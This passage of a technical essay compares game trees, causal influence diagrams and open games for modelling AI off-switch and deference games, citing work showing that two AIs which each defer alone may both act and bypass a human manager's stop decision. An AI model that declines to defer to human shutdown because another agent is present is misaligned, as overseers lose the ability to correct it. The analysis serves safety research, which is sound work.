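Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff. Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, and by our calculation there is also an equilibrium in which the AI asks only about legacy code and never runs modern code, while the human allows the code only on version 1.0. Its expected payoff is 3/4, but neither player can improve it alone. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude it, because the tree has no smaller subgames. In an open game with agency, we could exclude it by regrouping both decisions under one player, who could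 change both strategies at once, but this assumes that the human and the AI can coordinate.

Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, in which the AI always defers if the human sees only the first digit. If the human sees the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. More information for either player can't lower the best achievable payoff, but a designer who measured safety by deference would count the drop in deference as a setback.

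### Two AIs that defer only when alone

An AI that would defer to a human when it is the only AI may stop deferring when another AI is involved. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) give an example in which two AIs each control an advertising campaign and one manager can stop both. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes makes mistakes. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the result is worth the average of their values, weighted by budget share. Each AI expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the AIs' expected payoffs, with AI 1's first.

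| | AI 2 acts | AI 2 defers | AI 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| AI 1 defers | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| AI 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either AI switches off, the other prefers deferring to acting, by 0.49 to 0.48. But in the only pure equilibrium both act, even though each would expect more if both deferred. Each acts because the manager might run only the other AI's campaign if it waits.

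Agrawal and colleagues conclude that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept human correction, doesn't generally compose. They prove that it does if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, because the other AI's action then adds the same amount to the payoff of every move. A small departure from this condition can break the result. In one of their examples, with average errors from the human, an AI defers when it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An AI that expects 0.4 therefore defers when alone, but if the other AI's action raises that value by 0.15, it expects 0.55 and acts.

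In open games, "defers when the other AI is off" describes an AI's response to only one continuation. The parallel rule would find the equilibrium where both AIs act, but only because we already have the payoffs. Deriving the payoffs inside the model would be harder, because Bayesian open games and causal games assume a common prior, which the two AIs don't share.

### Comparing the three

All three models give the same answer to the original question, so the comparison concerns what else a modeller can do with them.

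| | Game tree | Causal game | Open game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of parts | redraw every branch that a change affects | replace the mechanism of one variable | replace a part with another of the same type |
| Questions about incentives | answered by solving the game | some answered from arrows alone | answered from best responses to a continuation |
| Causal interventions | compare separate trees | secret changes, known changes and counterfactuals have definitions | replace a part and decide by hand which players know |
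| Solution concepts | Nash, subgame perfect, sequential and others | Nash, subgame perfect and trembling hand perfect | Nash and Bayesian Nash, with subgame perfection in some settings |
| Agent boundaries | a label on each decision point | a label on each decision, which experiments can help to choose | a grouping of decisions, in the version with agency |
| Tools | standard equilibrium solvers | PyCID, a Python library | the Open Game Engine |
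| Use in AI safety | off-switch games | fairness, reward tampering, deception and shutdown | mainly a research proposal |

The best argument for open games is how easily we could replace the human with two reviewers. We didn't have to reconsider the AI, and we could have used any other review process that returns a value for deferring. *Game Petri Nets* asks of any compositional framework what one game passes to the next and how later games change the incentives of earlier players. The answer to both questions is the continuation, which the AI receives from the rest of the game and which determines the moves the AI accepts.

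But a causal game also lets us replace the human's mechanism and keep everything else, and in the tree we only had to change the values of two decision points. Hammond and colleagues' framework also has a counterpart to selection functions, called a rationality relation, which takes the rest of the game, including the other agents' strategies, and returns the strategies that an agent would accept. It can describe agents who settle for something good enough or who choose at random. The advantage of open games therefore lies in how they represent games, as Frey and colleagues acknowledge, and it matters most in models with many parts.

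The case for causal games is stronger when researchers lack numerical values or want to know the effect of a change. The graph showed that private information makes the human's decision depend on the AI's strategy, whatever the payoffs are. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such graphs, called multi-agent influence diagrams, to measure how changing a strategy before play affects the outcome.

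Still, the graph is the same whether the human errs 10% or 20% of the time, even though the AI defers in one case and acts in the other. A test based only on arrows therefore can't settle whether the AI will defer, which is the question the off-switch game was meant to answer. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis of Everitt and colleagues descriptive, and argues that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. An open game can also reproduce the two interventions in our example. For a known change, we replace the human's box and find the new equilibrium. For a secret one, we replace the box but keep the AI's old strategy. The causal game represents this difference explicitly, whereas in an open game the modeller has to keep track of it.

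For a game this small, the tree is the easiest to explain and needs the least new theory. Simple textbook games are also useful for testing AI systems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presents language models with two-player games in which each player has two moves. Adding descriptions of different rules or institutions to the prompts made the models choose the best joint outcome more often, by 4 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. Trees become unwieldy as private information grows. If the state consisted of 10 independent yes-or-no facts, our tree would have 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 ends.

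### Joining the two approaches

The idea of connecting the approaches dates back to the introduction of open games. *String diagrams for game theory* (2015) remarked that its diagrams seemed related to influence diagrams.

*Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) partly connects causal models to open games. It translates every causal graph into a string diagram in which each box is a mechanism, such as a function or a random process. An intervention changes boxes in the diagram. An open causal model has input wires that can be connected to another model, so causal models have the same kind of composition as open games. The theory doesn't cover games, so combining the two would still require adding players and their best responses.

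*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* instead makes causal decision models composable. Its models can have root variables, whose values come from outside the model. We can join two models by letting variables of one, called the bridge, supply the root variables of the other. If the second model meets a certain condition, we can solve it first for every value of the bridge, then solve the first model using only the resulting values. If each model has 1,000 strategies and the bridge has 10 possible values, we check about 11,000 cases instead of a million.

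The framework covers only one agent so far, but the AI and the perfect human in the off-switch game share a payoff, so we can treat them as one agent with two decisions. If we cut the game after the AI's move, the bridge consists of U and that move. When the AI defers, the best achievable payoff is 4 if U is 4 and 0 if U is −6. The payoff is U when it acts and 0 when it switches off. The AI's continuation in the open game has these same values.

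The condition is that the bridge can affect later payoffs only through what the later decision-maker knows or does. The off-switch game meets this condition because the human knows U and the AI's move. The file deletion game doesn't, because the human can't see the type of code, which affects the payoff. The method therefore no longer guarantees that we can solve the human's decision first. An extension to several agents, which the paper leaves for future work, would have to solve the decisions together in such cases.
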